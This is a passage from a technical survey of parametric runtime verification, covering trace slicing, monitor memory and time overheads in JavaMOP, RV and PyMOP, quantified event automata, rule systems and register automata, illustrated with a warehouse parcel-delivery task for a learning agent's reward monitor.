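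JavaMOP by default reports failures for any binding, so SafeEnum excludes these false alarms with two modifiers in its header. "full-binding" restricts failure reports to bindings that give a value to every parameter, which excludes e3 alone. "connected" requires an event to link the objects in a binding, which excludes the pair v1 and e3. The warehouse rule would need both modifiers, because the monitors for (p1) and (r2, p1) end up in "failed" even though the robots did nothing wrong. The delivery task needs neither, because it has a single parameter, so its only partial binding is ⊥, and the slice for ⊥ never contains a pickup.

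## The cost of one monitor per binding in memory and time

Slicing starts a new copy of the delivery machine D for each parcel, and algorithms A, B and C never remove one. A robot that handles a million parcels leaves a million entries in the table, nearly all for parcels it delivered long ago.

### Why some monitors must keep growing

Roşu and Chen argue that for some properties no algorithm can keep the monitor's memory bounded. Their example is a server that must authenticate every key before using it. When use(k) arrives, the monitor must check whether authenticate(k) came earlier. Without information about the server's code, it cannot rule out a later use of any key, so it must store every authenticated key, and the number of these keys has no upper limit.

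A monitor for n keys must distinguish all 2^n possible sets of authenticated keys, by the same argument that gave 2^n states for the delivery task. It therefore needs at least n bits of memory in any formalism.

Roşu and Chen add that monitoring can become slower with every event until the monitor runs out of resources. Unlike the growth in memory, this slowdown depends on the algorithm and the events. If each event names one key, a hash table finds that key's monitor in roughly constant time, however many keys it holds. Events that concern many bindings, such as "end" in the delivery task, take longer to process. In the warehouse example, a new robot's first charge creates one monitor for each pairing of that robot with a known parcel. With 100 robots and 10,000 parcels, the table can reach 101 × 10,001 entries, or just over a million.

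### Properties that let a monitor forget

The task "pick up at least one object" entirely avoids the overhead of one monitor per binding, because it ignores object identities. The delivery task partly avoids it, because the monitor only needs to store pending parcels.

Algorithm B needs a small addition to exploit this. When an object's monitor returns to the same state as the monitor for the empty binding ⊥, the algorithm can delete the object's entry. If the object appears again, the algorithm creates a new monitor in the current state of ⊥. Any data-free events in between would have moved both monitors in the same way, so the deletion changes no verdict. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the table holds only ⊥ and b. If the robot can carry three parcels, the table holds at most three parcel entries, even after a million deliveries. With several parameters the rule needs more care, because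 another binding may later need to copy its state from the deleted entry.

The rule does not help with authentication, because an authenticated key never returns to its initial state. The rule would help if the server could also revoke keys. It also does not help with a ban on picking up the same object twice, unless the monitor has information that some objects can never appear again.

### Discarding monitors for dead objects

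Once a Java program can no longer reach an object, no later event can involve it, and the garbage collector may reclaim its memory. An ordinary reference from the monitor's table would keep the object reachable, so monitoring tools use weak references, which do not prevent collection.

When a binding contains two objects, the tool also needs a rule for what to do with the monitor if only one of them dies. The version of JavaMOP that Roşu and Chen describe discards a monitor only when all its objects are dead. They compare it with RV, its commercial successor, which analyses the property in advance and discards a monitor as soon as no possible future event could make it report anything. *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (Jin, Meredith and colleagues, 2011) focuses on this problem and describes the number of monitors as enormous in practice.

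With the violation pattern `create next* update+ next`, every match for an iterator i7 over a collection c3 must end with next(i7). If i7 is garbage-collected while c3 is still alive, no match is possible. JavaMOP keeps the monitor anyway, while RV discards it. If the monitors were kept, a program that iterates over a long-lived collection a million times would leave a million useless ones.

If c3 dies first, Roşu and Chen keep the monitor because the iterator alone can still complete a violation. Giles Reger's *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* refines this by noting that the iterator can do so only if the program updated c3 before it died. Otherwise, the pattern still needs an update to c3, which can no longer happen.

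| History of c3 and i7 | Only i7 is dead | Only c3 is dead |
|---|---|---|
| No update since the creation of i7 | discard | discard |
| At least one update since then | discard | keep |

An object's death can also determine the verdict. If a program must close every file it opens, and an open file becomes unreachable, the property has failed because nothing can close that file any more. According to Reger, the first implementation of weak references in JavaMOP missed some such violations, and its developers later corrected it. Reger proposes treating death as an ordinary event and automatically adding transitions for it to the automaton. In the delivery task, the corresponding event would be the destruction of a parcel, which is a failure if the parcel was pending.

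Garbage collectors usually run only when a program needs space, so the signal that an object is dead may reach the monitor late. Reger suggests static analysis, which examines the code before it runs. If a method creates a file object and does not return it, pass it to another method or store it elsewhere, the object is unreachable by the time the method ends, so a tool can insert a "garbage" event there. Reger had not implemented this in 2017 and expected a modest benefit. The analysis works best for short-lived objects within one method, which modern garbage collectors already reclaim quickly.

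Tools can also avoid creating useless monitors. *Efficient Formalism-Independent Monitoring of Parametric Properties* (Chen, Meredith and colleagues, 2009) introduced enable sets, which record for each event which parameters must already have values for the event to contribute to a match. Suppose that a program must not change a map while it iterates over a collection obtained from that map. A violation starts with the creation of the collection from the map, so an iterator over any other collection needs no monitor. In the paper's tests, overhead exceeded 10% in 7 of 66 cases with enable sets and in 9 of 66 without them. Enable sets helped more with memory. In two cases, JavaMOP ran out of memory without them and finished with them.

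### The DaCapo measurements of 2012

Roşu and Chen measured the cost that remains after such optimisations and published the results in February 2012. They ran 15 Java programs from the DaCapo benchmark suite on a 2.66 GHz Pentium 4 computer with 2 GB of memory. They monitored the programs with JavaMOP, RV and Tracematches, a competing tool designed for regular patterns.

All five properties concerned iterators. HasNext requires checking for another element, UnsafeIter forbids updating a collection during iteration, and UnsafeMapIter extends that ban to maps. UnsafeSyncColl and UnsafeSyncMap require synchronised access when a program iterates over a synchronised collection or map.

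The table gives the results for UnsafeIter on five of the programs. Overhead is the extra running time, so 100% means the program took twice as long.

| Program | Tracematches | JavaMOP | RV | Events | Monitors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloat | 19,194% | 569% | 251% | 81 million | 1.9 million |
| avrora | 637% | 311% | 118% | 1.4 million | 909,000 |
| pmd | 1,423% | 162% | 123% | 6.4 million | 551,000 |
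| h2 | 128% | 9% | 4% | 12 million | 3,700 |
| sunflow | 7% | 2% | 0% | 1.3 million | 2 |

Without monitoring, bloat ran for 3.6 seconds. These overheads raise that to almost 12 minutes with Tracematches, 24 seconds with JavaMOP and 13 seconds with RV. Bloat is an extreme case, which Roşu and Chen took from an older release of DaCapo because it produces large overheads. On 11 of the 15 programs, JavaMOP and RV both had overheads below 10% for this property.

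The number of events explains little of the variation. Avrora and sunflow produced similar numbers of events, but avrora needed 909,000 monitors and sunflow needed two. Monitor lifetimes also matter. Under HasNext, h2 created 6.5 million monitors but had an overhead of only 17% with JavaMOP, which Roşu and Chen attribute to the monitors' short lives.

Disposing of unnecessary monitors saves memory. In one execution, bloat created 941,466 iterators, but at most 19,605 of them (about 2%) existed at the same time. Monitoring UnsafeIter raised bloat's peak memory from 4.9 MB to 147 MB with JavaMOP and to 79 MB with RV. RV flagged 1.8 million of its 1.9 million monitors as unnecessary, and Java had reclaimed 1.6 million by the end.

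Only part of RV's advantage comes from the collector. It flagged no monitors for the two synchronisation properties, yet on bloat with UnsafeSyncColl the overhead was 212% with RV and 746% with JavaMOP. That gain must have come from RV's other improvements, specialised data structures and a cache of recently used monitors.

Tracematches used only 7.7 MB on bloat because of memory optimisations that work only for finite automata. But it was by far the slowest of the three and failed to finish 9 of its 75 runs within an hour.

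### Monitoring software tests, 2024 to 2026

More recent studies monitor many properties at once in the test suites of ordinary software projects. They report overhead as a ratio, so 2x means the tests took twice as long with monitoring. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, ran JavaMOP on 1,544 Java projects with 160 specifications. The mean ratio was 23.6x and the median was 7.9x. The largest absolute overhead was 28.7 hours, for tests that normally took 47 seconds.

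Instrumentation, which inserts the code that reports events, took 60.5% of this time and did not involve the table of monitors. Creating monitors and handling events took 15.5%, and waiting for locks took 9.3%. The table dominated the running time only in the most expensive few per cent of projects, one of which spent a day on a single specification. Garbage collection took only 1.7%, but the machine had 512 GB of memory.

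Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) compared the slicing algorithms in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*. Their tool, PyMOP, monitored 1,463 Python projects against 73 specifications, with limits of 15 GB of memory and four hours. Algorithm C completed 1,437 projects. Algorithm C+, which creates monitors only on designated creation events, completed 1,462. Algorithm D, which uses enable sets, completed all 1,463. The failures often came from creating too many monitors.

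On the 1,437 projects that all the online algorithms completed, the mean ratio was 34.0x for algorithm B, 17.2x for C and 12.3x for D. But the times of B, C and D were within five seconds of each other in 68% of these projects. Shen and colleagues also warn that enable sets can be unnecessary overhead for specifications about single objects, and the delivery task is one of these.

In a newer evaluation, *PyMOP*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2026) from the same group also measured memory. They ran 81 specifications on 839 projects. On average, the tests took 26 times as long and had a memory overhead of 5.7 times. When PyMOP also monitored third-party libraries, these averages rose to 180 and 8.7. They attribute the higher memory use mainly to large numbers of monitors and the data structures around them.

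Many of these monitors are redundant. Guan and Legunsen found that only 0.13% of 3.4 billion monitored traces were unique, meaning they differed in their events or in the places in the code where the events occurred. *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring* (Kim, Dutta and Legunsen, 2025) uses this finding in a tool called Valg. Valg treats each decision to create or skip a monitor as a small reinforcement learning problem, with a reward for monitors that yield a new trace and a penalty for redundant ones. On 64 projects, Valg was up to 20.2 times as fast as JavaMOP and still found 99.6% of the violations.

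### From test suites to a training loop

That saving does not carry over to rewards. A tester gains nothing from watching the same correct sequence twice, but an agent must get the right reward for every parcel it delivers, so a reward monitor cannot skip a parcel just because its slice matches an earlier one.

Other parts of the overhead would probably be lower in training. The labelling function already reports events, so training has no direct counterpart to the instrumentation that accounts for most of the overhead in most Java projects, although detecting events in images may itself be slow. The overhead ratios also depend on how fast the program runs without monitoring, so time per event is a better guide for a loop that spends most of its time on a simulator and a neural network. Dividing the extra time by the number of events in the 2012 results for RV and UnsafeIter gives about 0.1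 microseconds for bloat and 11 for avrora. Even the higher figure would be negligible if an environment step takes several milliseconds.

The table can also start empty in each episode, so its size depends on the objects in one episode, not on the length of training. But within an episode, nothing corresponds to Java's garbage collector. The monitor receives only a parcel's number, so the environment would have to emit an event such as remove(4711) to show that parcel 4711 will not return. This event would also help if the environment reuses numbers. Reger encountered this reuse problem in recorded Java traces, where a new object can have the same identity code as a dead one, and recommends recording when objects are created or become garbage.

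None of these studies trained an agent on the monitors' output, so they leave out the memory and time needed to include the monitors' states in the agent's observation. Many off-policy learners store a large number of past steps and train on them repeatedly. Each stored step would need its own copy of the pending set at that moment. With ten pending parcels in each of a million stored steps, the store would hold ten million identities, even if the live table never holds more than ten.

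## Quantified event automata: combining "for every" and "there is"

Slicing produces one verdict per binding, and a separate rule combines the verdicts. The usual rule accepts a trace if every slice is acceptable. This can express "for every parcel" but not "every parcel has some depot that accepted it before it was delivered". *Quantified Event Automata* (Barringer, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) extended slicing to requirements that combine "for every" and "there is" in this way. It also let a monitor store values that change during the trace, and let one event name appear with different variables.

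### A list of quantifiers and an automaton

One of the two parts of a quantified event automaton (QEA) is an event automaton ⟨Q, A, δ, q₀, F⟩, with a finite set of states Q, an alphabet A of events that may contain variables, a set of transitions δ, an initial state q₀ and a set of final states F. Each transition has an event, a guard (a condition on the variables' values) and an assignment that can change those values. If no transition applies to an event, the automaton stays in its current state.

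The other part is a prefix, a list of variables, each marked ∀ ("for every") or ∃ ("there is"). Variables not in the prefix are free.

For the parcel rule, accept(d, p) means that depot d accepts parcel p. The automaton starts in "waiting". From there, accept(d, p) leads to "accepted" and deliver(p) leads to "too late". No transition leaves either state. "Waiting" and "accepted" are final. The prefix is ∀p ∃d.

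Whether a QEA accepts a trace τ depends on Dom(τ)(x), the set of values that x takes when the monitor matches the events in τ with the events in A that mention x. The monitor works through the prefix from left to right and collects a binding θ, which is empty at first:

- For ∀x, the rest of the QEA must hold for every value v in Dom(τ)(x), with x ↦ v added to θ.
- For ∃x, the rest must hold for at least one such v.
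- At the end of the prefix, the monitor substitutes the values in θ into the automaton and drops every event that matches nothing in the resulting alphabet. The QEA holds for θ if the automaton can finish the remaining events in a final state.

A quantifier can have its own guard, such as x ≠ y, which restricts the values it ranges over. The filtering in the last step resembles slicing, but the events keep their data, so free variables can still take values from it.

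The delivery task needs only the prefix ∀x in front of the two-state machine D, with "idle" as its one final state. The prefix produces a single overall verdict, which the binder Λ could not do.

### Swapping the quantifiers

Suppose two depots accept one parcel each and both parcels are then delivered:

accept(d1, p1) accept(d2, p2) deliver(p1) deliver(p2)

The domain of p is {p1, p2} and the domain of d is {d1, d2}, which gives four bindings:

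| Parcel | Depot | Events that remain | Last state | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | d1 | accept(d1, p1) deliver(p1) | accepted | yes |
| p1 | d2 | deliver(p1) | too late | no |
| p2 | d1 | deliver(p2) | too late | no |
| p2 | d2 | accept(d2, p2) deliver(p2) | accepted | yes |

With ∀p ∃d, each parcel needs at least one "yes" among its own rows. Both parcels have one, so the QEA accepts the trace. With ∃d ∀p, a single depot needs a "yes" for every parcel. Depot d1 fails on p2 and d2 fails on p1, so the QEA rejects the same trace. If d1 had also accepted p2 before p2 was delivered, both versions would accept.

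The two versions also differ on the empty trace, where both domains are empty. A "for every" over no values is true and a "there is" over no values is false, so ∀p ∃d accepts the empty trace and ∃d ∀p rejects it.

Longer prefixes work the same way. Barringer and colleagues use the prefix ∀v ∃p ∀c for an election rule that every voter v must belong to some party p and rank every candidate c of that party. In their trace, Tom belongs to the red party and Ali to the blue. Jim and Flo are red candidates, and Don is the only blue one. Tom ranks Jim, and Ali ranks Don. Two voters, two parties and three candidates make 12 bindings, and the automaton accepts for five of them. Ali passes because he has ranked Don. Tom fails with red because he has not ranked Flo, and with blue because he is not a member, so the QEA rejects the trace. It would accept if Tom also ranked Flo.

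### Verdicts while the trace is still growing

Barringer and colleagues extend the slicing algorithms to collect the domains and run the automata in a single pass, although the acceptance rule seems to require two. A new binding again copies its state from the most informative existing one. For example, if a depot d3 first appears after p1 is delivered, the pair (p1, d3) starts in "too late".

The monitor for quantified event automata reports strong verdicts, which no further event can change, and weak verdicts, which hold only for the trace so far. It can report strong failure only if all the quantifiers are universal, and strong success only if all are existential. With ∀p ∃d, a parcel delivered without any acceptance permanently breaks the rule, since every later acceptance comes too late, but the monitor still reports only a weak failure.

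Mixed quantifiers also need more bindings. Zhang, Kaur and colleagues point out in *Runtime verification of parametric properties using SMEDL* (2019) that a QEA monitor records every combination of domain values that has at least one relevant event, while JavaMOP creates fewer. With 100 depots and 10,000 delivered parcels, the parcel rule needs a million pairs, even if each parcel visits only one depot.

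### Free variables

In an auction, each bid for an item must exceed the previous bid for that item. If the event is bid(item, amount) and both variables are slicing parameters, bids of 10 and 12 for the same hat belong to different bindings, so no monitor compares them. To check the rule, each monitor must keep the item fixed while letting the amount vary.

The QEA of Barringer and colleagues has the prefix ∀item and two free variables, max and new. The first bid for an item stores its amount in max. Each later bid stores its amount in new. If new > max, the automaton assigns max := new and stays in the same state. Otherwise it moves to a non-final state that it can never leave. Here is a run with two items:

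| Event | max for the hat | max for the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| bid(hat, 10) | 10 | – | first bid for the hat |
| bid(ball, 4) | 10 | 4 | first bid for the ball |
| bid(hat, 12) | 12 | 4 | allowed, since 12 > 10 |
| bid(ball, 4) | 12 | 4 | failure, since 4 is not greater than 4 |

With one shared maximum, the monitor would have wrongly failed the second bid. In JavaMOP, a programmer would usually write such a comparison as ordinary code that runs when the event arrives.

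Free variables also let an automaton forbid the agent from holding two objects at once, which slicing could not do with only the events pick(x) and deliver(x). Barringer and colleagues give an equivalent rule for philosophers who may not talk at the same time. The warehouse automaton has no quantifiers. It starts in "empty", and pick(x) stores the object in x and leads to "carrying". From there, deliver(y) with the guard y = x leads back to "empty", and pick(y) with the guard y ≠ x leads to "overloaded". Slicing cannot treat pick(x) and pick(y) differently because it requires each event name to have one fixed list of variables.

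If "empty" is the only final state, this automaton expresses the delivery task for an agent that can carry only one object at a time. This variant needs only one memory cell, x. The general delivery task still needs ∀x.

A free variable can sometimes replace an existential quantifier. In the parcel rule, for example, the prefix can be just ∀p, with d left free. The monitor for p1 then reads accept(d, p1) for any depot and moves to "accepted" if at least one such event precedes the delivery, which is what ∀p ∃d requires. The 10,000 parcels then require about 10,000 monitors instead of a million, and because the only quantifier is universal, a delivery without acceptance is immediately a strong failure. The version with ∃d ∀p cannot be simplified this way, because one depot must work for all parcels and each monitor has its own free variables.

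In *From parametric trace slicing to rule systems*, Reger and Rydeheard (2021) consider it rare in practice to need an existential quantifier that free variables cannot replace. But free variables make it harder to decide whether a monitor can still fail, and so whether it is safe to discard, because a tool must also work out whether the guards on the remaining paths can ever be true. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* describes this as a dramatic increase in complexity.

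### Quantifiers range over values in the trace

As in slicing, "every parcel" means every parcel that has appeared in an event. A parcel's identity enters Dom(τ)(p) at the parcel's first event and stays there for the rest of the trace.

Suppose the warehouse contains parcels p1 and p9, and every parcel must be delivered. The QEA has the prefix ∀p, and its automaton starts in a non-final state and moves to a final one on deliver(p). On the trace deliver(p1), the domain is {p1}, so the QEA accepts even though p9 has not been delivered.

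The environment can fix this by emitting an event stock(p9) at the start of the episode. The programmer must also add stock(p) to the automaton's alphabet, or the monitor will ignore the event. The automaton needs no transition for stock(p), since the event's only purpose is to put p9 in the domain. The copy for p9 then stays in its non-final initial state, and the QEA rejects the trace until p9 is delivered.

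Existential quantifiers have the opposite problem. Suppose that at least one depot must stay unused, and that accept(d, p) is the only event that mentions depots. The domain then contains only depots that have accepted a parcel, so the QEA rejects every trace, even if ten depots are empty. Here too, the environment would have to report the depots in separate events.

### Combining verdicts in a network of monitors

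SMEDL is a monitoring framework from the University of Pennsylvania in which monitors send events to one another. For the election rule, Zhang and colleagues create a monitor for a voter, a party and a candidate only after events have linked all three. Other monitors combine the verdicts one quantifier at a time. The first requires success for every candidate, the next for at least one party, and the last for every voter.

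On the trace with Tom and Ali, this creates five monitors below the combining ones, two for memberships and three for candidates. The QEA monitor's table has 15 entries, including one that pairs Ali with Jim and the red party, even though Ali does not belong to that party. Zhang and colleagues simplify the comparison by assuming that all memberships come before all candidacies and all candidacies before all rankings.

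The extra entries can also change a verdict when the rule changes. Suppose voters must now rank the candidates of every party they belong to. In SMEDL, the programmer changes the party monitor from "at least one" to "all". In the QEA, changing ∃p to ∀p is not enough, because the binding of Ali, red and Jim is in a non-final state and would count as a violation. The programmer must also add a guard to the quantifier or make the initial state final.

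SMEDL loses some of this advantage when the missing links matter. For the rule that every voter must belong to every party, Zhang and colleagues had to add monitors that count all the parties in the trace. They designed each network by hand. As of 2019, they had no general procedure for building the combining monitors and had not finished proving that the translation from QEA is correct.

### Which temporal formulas survive slicing

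First-order temporal logic adds quantifiers over data to the temporal operators, so the delivery task can be written as ∀x □(pick(x) → ◇deliver(x)). A QEA with the prefix ∀x looks similar, but the temporal formula is evaluated over the whole trace, while a sliced monitor receives only the events for its own binding.

Reger and Rydeheard (2015) identified fragments of first-order temporal logic that are "sliceable" and translated formulas in them into automata that work on slices. Zhang and colleagues describe these fragments as syntactic, which means a tool can tell from a formula's form whether it belongs to one.

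The delivery task shows why some formulas have to be excluded. Compare two formulas on the trace pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) deliver(b):

- ∀x □(pick(x) → ◇deliver(x)) is true on the whole trace. For each object it is also true on that object's slice, "pick deliver". Events about other objects cannot affect whether a delivery comes later.
- ∀x □(pick(x) → ○deliver(x)) requires the delivery to be the very next event. It is false on the whole trace, because pick(b) follows pick(a), but true on both slices.

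A translation to slices can keep the verdict of the first formula. For the second it would turn a failure into a success.

The position of the quantifier matters too. The formula □∃x pick(x) means that the agent picks up some object at every step, and it is true of the trace pick(a) pick(b). A QEA has all its quantifiers at the front, and moving ∃x there gives ∃x □pick(x), which means that the agent picks up the same object at every step and is false of this trace. Over a fixed domain, moving ∀x from inside □ to the front preserves the meaning, but moving ∃x can change it.

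The quantifiers' domains can also differ. Barringer and colleagues note that in an earlier temporal logic by Volker Stolz, quantifiers range only over values in the current state. In a QEA they range over values from the whole trace, so a translation that ignores this difference may change the meaning of even a formula with the right shape.

### From quantified automata to rules

A rule system stores its memory as a set of facts, and each event can add or remove some of them. Two rules are enough for the delivery task:

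- Start: on pick(x), if there is no fact Pending(x), add Pending(x) and keep Start.
- Pending(x): on deliver(x), remove this fact.

The system rejects a trace if any Pending fact remains at the end. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the facts are Start and Pending(b), so apart from Start, the memory contains exactly the pending objects.

Reger and Rydeheard translate QEAs into such systems automatically. They create one kind of fact for each combination of an automaton state and a set of variables that already have values. With |Q| states and |X| quantified variables, there are up to |Q| × 2^|X| kinds. For D, the translation produces "idle" without an object, "idle" with an object and "pending" with an object.

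The difficult part of the translation is making a new binding copy its state from the most informative existing one. A slicing algorithm ensures this through the order of its search, but rules have no such order, so each rule that adds a variable to a binding also checks that no fact with a larger compatible binding exists. The translation also adds transitions for events that mention a new value but do not concern the current binding, because a rule system registers a value only when a rule fires.

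The result accepts exactly the same traces as the QEA. For automata without free variables, Reger and Rydeheard prove the stronger claim that, after every trace, the facts contain the same bindings in the same states as the QEA monitor. For automata with free variables, they give a proof sketch.

The extra checks and facts make the rules slower. On four traces for the rule about iterators and collections, the translated system took roughly three times as long as a handwritten one. Much of the extra work was redundant, and after Reger and Rydeheard removed it, the two systems were about equally fast.

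Their redundancy criterion also covers deleting delivered parcels from a slicing table, and it extends to several parameters. A monitor can discard a binding if the binding is in the same state as the largest smaller binding and every path from that state to a non-final state mentions all of the binding's variables again.

The second condition prevents errors in rules with several variables. Suppose a QEA has the prefix ∀x ∀y ∀z and uses the events g(z) and f(x, y), where f(x, y) leads to a non-final state. On the trace g(1) f(2, 3), the binding z = 1 is still in the initial state after the first event. If the monitor discarded that binding, it could not form the complete binding x = 2, y = 3, z = 1 when f(2, 3) occurs, and it would miss the failure.

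The translation does not cover existential quantifiers, and Reger and Rydeheard did not know how to add them in general. It therefore handles the parcel rule with a free d, but not with ∃d ∀p. Reger and Rydeheard say the election rule is very difficult to write with rules. An earlier version had to record every fact and compute the verdict at a special event at the end of the trace. The translation also omits automata that accept a trace if only one of several possible runs succeeds, although they think adding these would be fairly simple.

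Conversely, some rule systems have no equivalent in slicing. Reger and Rydeheard cite a property about the order in which a program acquires locks, which depends on whether one lock is reachable from another through a chain of others. The chain can have any length, so a fixed list of quantified variables cannot represent every lock in it, but rules can keep adding facts until they reach its end.

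*MARQ*, by Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard, describes a dedicated tool for QEA monitoring, built with the indexing and garbage-collection techniques of earlier slicing tools. The gitmoss.fyi catalogue entry *QEA* (2025) lists a public implementation of QEA as unmaintained and last updated in 2019.

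## Register automata: storing identities and recognising new ones

When the carrying capacity is one, a quantified event automaton can check the delivery task with a single free variable as a memory cell. Register automata are finite machines with a fixed number of such cells. Research on them since the 1990s shows exactly which delivery rules a fixed number of cells can check.

### Data words and registers

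A data word is a finite sequence in which every position has a letter from a finite alphabet and a value from an infinite set. The trace pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a) is a data word with the letters "pick pick deliver" and the values a, b, a. The values have no order or internal structure, so a machine can only test whether two of them are equal. *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* (Demri and Lazić, 2009) therefore describes a data word by its letters and by which positions share a value. Its first example, the letters "aab" with equal values at the first and third positions, is the trace above if the letter a stands for "pick" and the letter b for "deliver".

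Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced the basic machine in 1994 under the name "finite-memory automaton". A register automaton with k registers consists of

- a finite set of states, including an initial state and some accepting states;
- k registers, each of which is empty or holds one value;
- a finite set of transitions, each of which applies to one event name, tests whether the event's value equals the contents of particular registers, and may store the value in a register.

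A configuration is a state together with the contents of the registers. A register automaton has infinitely many possible configurations, but its list of transitions is finite and need not name any object.

Definitions of register automata differ slightly between papers. In the 1994 version, as Tzevelekos restates it in *Fresh-Register Automata* (2011), no two registers may hold the same value, and a value that matches no register must overwrite one of them. Demri and Lazić drop both requirements, so the same task may need one register fewer under their definition. The register counts below use their definition.

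Tzevelekos states as a proposition that if a register automaton accepts a trace, it also accepts the trace after any one-to-one renaming of values that leaves the initial register contents unchanged. A register automaton therefore cannot treat parcel 4711 differently from parcel 4712 unless one of them is in a register from the start. Register automata only test values for equality, so a rule about parcels heavier than 20 kg needs richer predicates, which symbolic automata provide.

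### Delivering the object just picked up

Suppose the agent must deliver each object before picking up another. One register and three states are enough, however many objects there are:

| State | Event | Is the value in the register? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | pick | either | carrying, and store the value |
| empty | deliver | either | empty |
| carrying | pick | yes | carrying |
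| carrying | pick | no | failed |
| carrying | deliver | yes | empty |
| carrying | deliver | no | carrying |

The machine starts in "empty", its only accepting state, and never leaves "failed" once it gets there. On the trace pick(a) deliver(b) deliver(a) pick(4711), it stores a and moves to "carrying". It ignores deliver(b) because b is not in the register. Then deliver(a) matches, so the machine returns to "empty", and pick(4711) overwrites a with 4711. The machine rejects the trace if it ends here, but accepts it if deliver(4711) comes next.

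In the 1994 version, the machine would have to store b when it reads deliver(b). With only one register, b would replace a, so the machine needs a second register for values it can safely overwrite.

An agent that can carry three objects needs three registers. The state records which registers hold pending objects, which gives eight combinations, and a ninth state represents "failed". The finite machine for this variant needed 176 states for ten objects and would need more for eleven, while the register automaton needs nine for any number of objects. A learning agent would have to observe the state and up to three stored identities.

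### Why no fixed number of registers is enough

The general delivery task sets no limit on how many objects can be pending. Suppose a machine with two registers accepted exactly the traces that satisfy it. It would then accept

pick(a) pick(b) pick(c) deliver(a) deliver(b) deliver(c)

After the three pickups, the registers hold at most two of the three identities. Suppose b is missing and we replace deliver(b) with deliver(z), where z has never appeared. No register holds b or z, so every later equality test gives the same result for z as for b. The machine can follow the same transitions and accept the new trace, although b is still pending.

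The proof for k registers is the same. Suppose the agent picks up k + 1 objects that are not in the initial registers, then delivers them all. The machine must have an accepting run on this trace. After the pickups, at least one object's identity x is in no register. Let z be an identity that appears neither in the trace nor in any register, and exchange x and z in the rest of the run. The exchange leaves the configuration after the pickups unchanged, so the result is still a valid accepting run. But the agent never delivers x in the new trace, so the machine accepts a trace it should reject.

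This proof does not assume that the machine has only one possible run, so it also covers nondeterministic automata, which may have several runs on the same trace and accept if at least one run accepts. Adding states does not help either.

Counting configurations gives a number of objects at which a deterministic machine must fail. With 24 objects, a machine with 1,000 states and three registers has at most 1,000 × 25³ = 15,625,000 configurations, because each register holds one of the 24 objects or its initial content. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible pending sets, so at least two of them lead to the same configuration, and the machine gives the wrong verdict on some continuation of one of them.

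### Detecting a violation with one register

A nondeterministic automaton needs only one register to accept exactly the traces that violate the delivery task. It starts in "searching". At each pickup, it can either keep searching or guess that the agent will not deliver this object later. If it makes that guess, it stores the object's identity and moves to "owed", the only accepting state. A later delivery of the stored object ends that run in a rejecting state.

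On pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the automaton has three possible runs:

| Guess | After pick(a) | After pick(b) | After deliver(a) | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | searching | searching | searching | no |
| a | owed, a stored | owed, a stored | rejected | no |
| b | searching | owed, b stored | owed, b stored | yes |

One run accepts, so the automaton correctly reports a violation. If deliver(b) followed, that run would also end in the rejecting state, leaving no accepting run.

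Together with the impossibility proof, this shows that nondeterministic register automata, unlike ordinary finite automata, are not closed under complement. An automaton with one register can accept the traces that contain a violation, but none can accept exactly the traces without a violation, however many registers it has.

### Branching to every pending object

A universal automaton has the same kinds of transitions as a nondeterministic one, but accepts only if all its runs accept. Demri and Lazić show that replacing "some run" with "all runs" and swapping accepting with rejecting turns a nondeterministic automaton with n registers into a universal one, also with n registers, that accepts exactly the inputs the original rejects. Applying this to the machine that detects violations gives a universal automaton with one register for the delivery task.

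The universal automaton branches at every pickup. One branch keeps scanning for later pickups, and the other stores the object and waits for its delivery. After pick(a) pick(b) deliver(a), the branch for a has succeeded but the branch for b is still waiting, so the automaton rejects.

Demri and Lazić also give a temporal logic for such requirements. Its freeze quantifier ↓₁ stores the current value in register 1, and ↑₁ is true wherever the current value equals the stored one. The delivery task becomes

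□(pick → ↓₁ ◇(deliver ∧ ↑₁))

This formula requires every pickup to be followed by a delivery with the same value. A general translation turns any formula with n registers into an alternating automaton with n registers. Alternating automata can combine "some run" and "all runs" conditions. One of Demri and Lazić's examples adds to this task the condition that no object may be picked up twice, and it also needs only one register.

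The universal automaton gives the same verdict as the binder Λ when every binding must be satisfied. Its waiting branches correspond to the monitors for pending objects. But each branch reads the whole trace, so register automata can also check the rule that the delivery must be the next event after the pick, which slicing gets wrong: □(pick → ↓₁ ○(deliver ∧ ↑₁)).

Although the universal automaton has a single register, a program that runs it must keep track of all its branches, and there is one waiting branch for each pending object. Repeated pickups of the same object create branches with the same state and stored value, and if the program merges these, its memory is exactly the pending set.

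### Locally and globally fresh identities

Kaminski and Francez's automata can recognise a locally fresh identity, meaning one that no register currently holds. Tzevelekos added transitions for globally fresh identities, which have not appeared earlier in the trace. A configuration of the resulting fresh-register automaton is a triple (q, σ, H), where q is the state, σ gives the register contents and H is the set of values seen so far.

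Two small automata show the difference. Each has one register and a transition that stores a fresh value:

- If the transition requires local freshness, the automaton accepts every sequence in which neighbouring values differ, such as a b a.
- If the transition requires global freshness, the automaton accepts only sequences without repetition, so it rejects a b a at the last step.

*Automata over Infinite Alphabets*, by Murawski and Tzevelekos, gives a memory allocator as an example of global freshness. The corresponding rule in the warehouse is that no object may be picked up twice. No nondeterministic register automaton without global freshness can express this rule, but an alternating one with a single register can, because at every pickup it can start a branch that checks whether the same object is picked up again.

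Global freshness does not solve the delivery task. A fresh-register automaton records every identity in H, but it can use H only to test whether a value is new. It cannot remove an identity from H after delivery, or distinguish a delivered object from a pending one if neither is in a register.

A small change to the earlier proof confirms this. Suppose the agent picks up and delivers k + 1 objects one by one, then picks up k + 1 others, then delivers those. Just before the last group of deliveries, the k registers must lack some delivered object y and some pending object x. Both are in H, so exchanging them in the rest of the run does not change the result of any test. The automaton therefore accepts a trace that delivers y a second time and never delivers x.

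Research on fresh-register automata continues. *Bisimilarity in Fresh-Register Automata* (Murawski, Ramsay and Tzevelekos, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether two such automata can match each other's steps.

### Storing the pending set in a history

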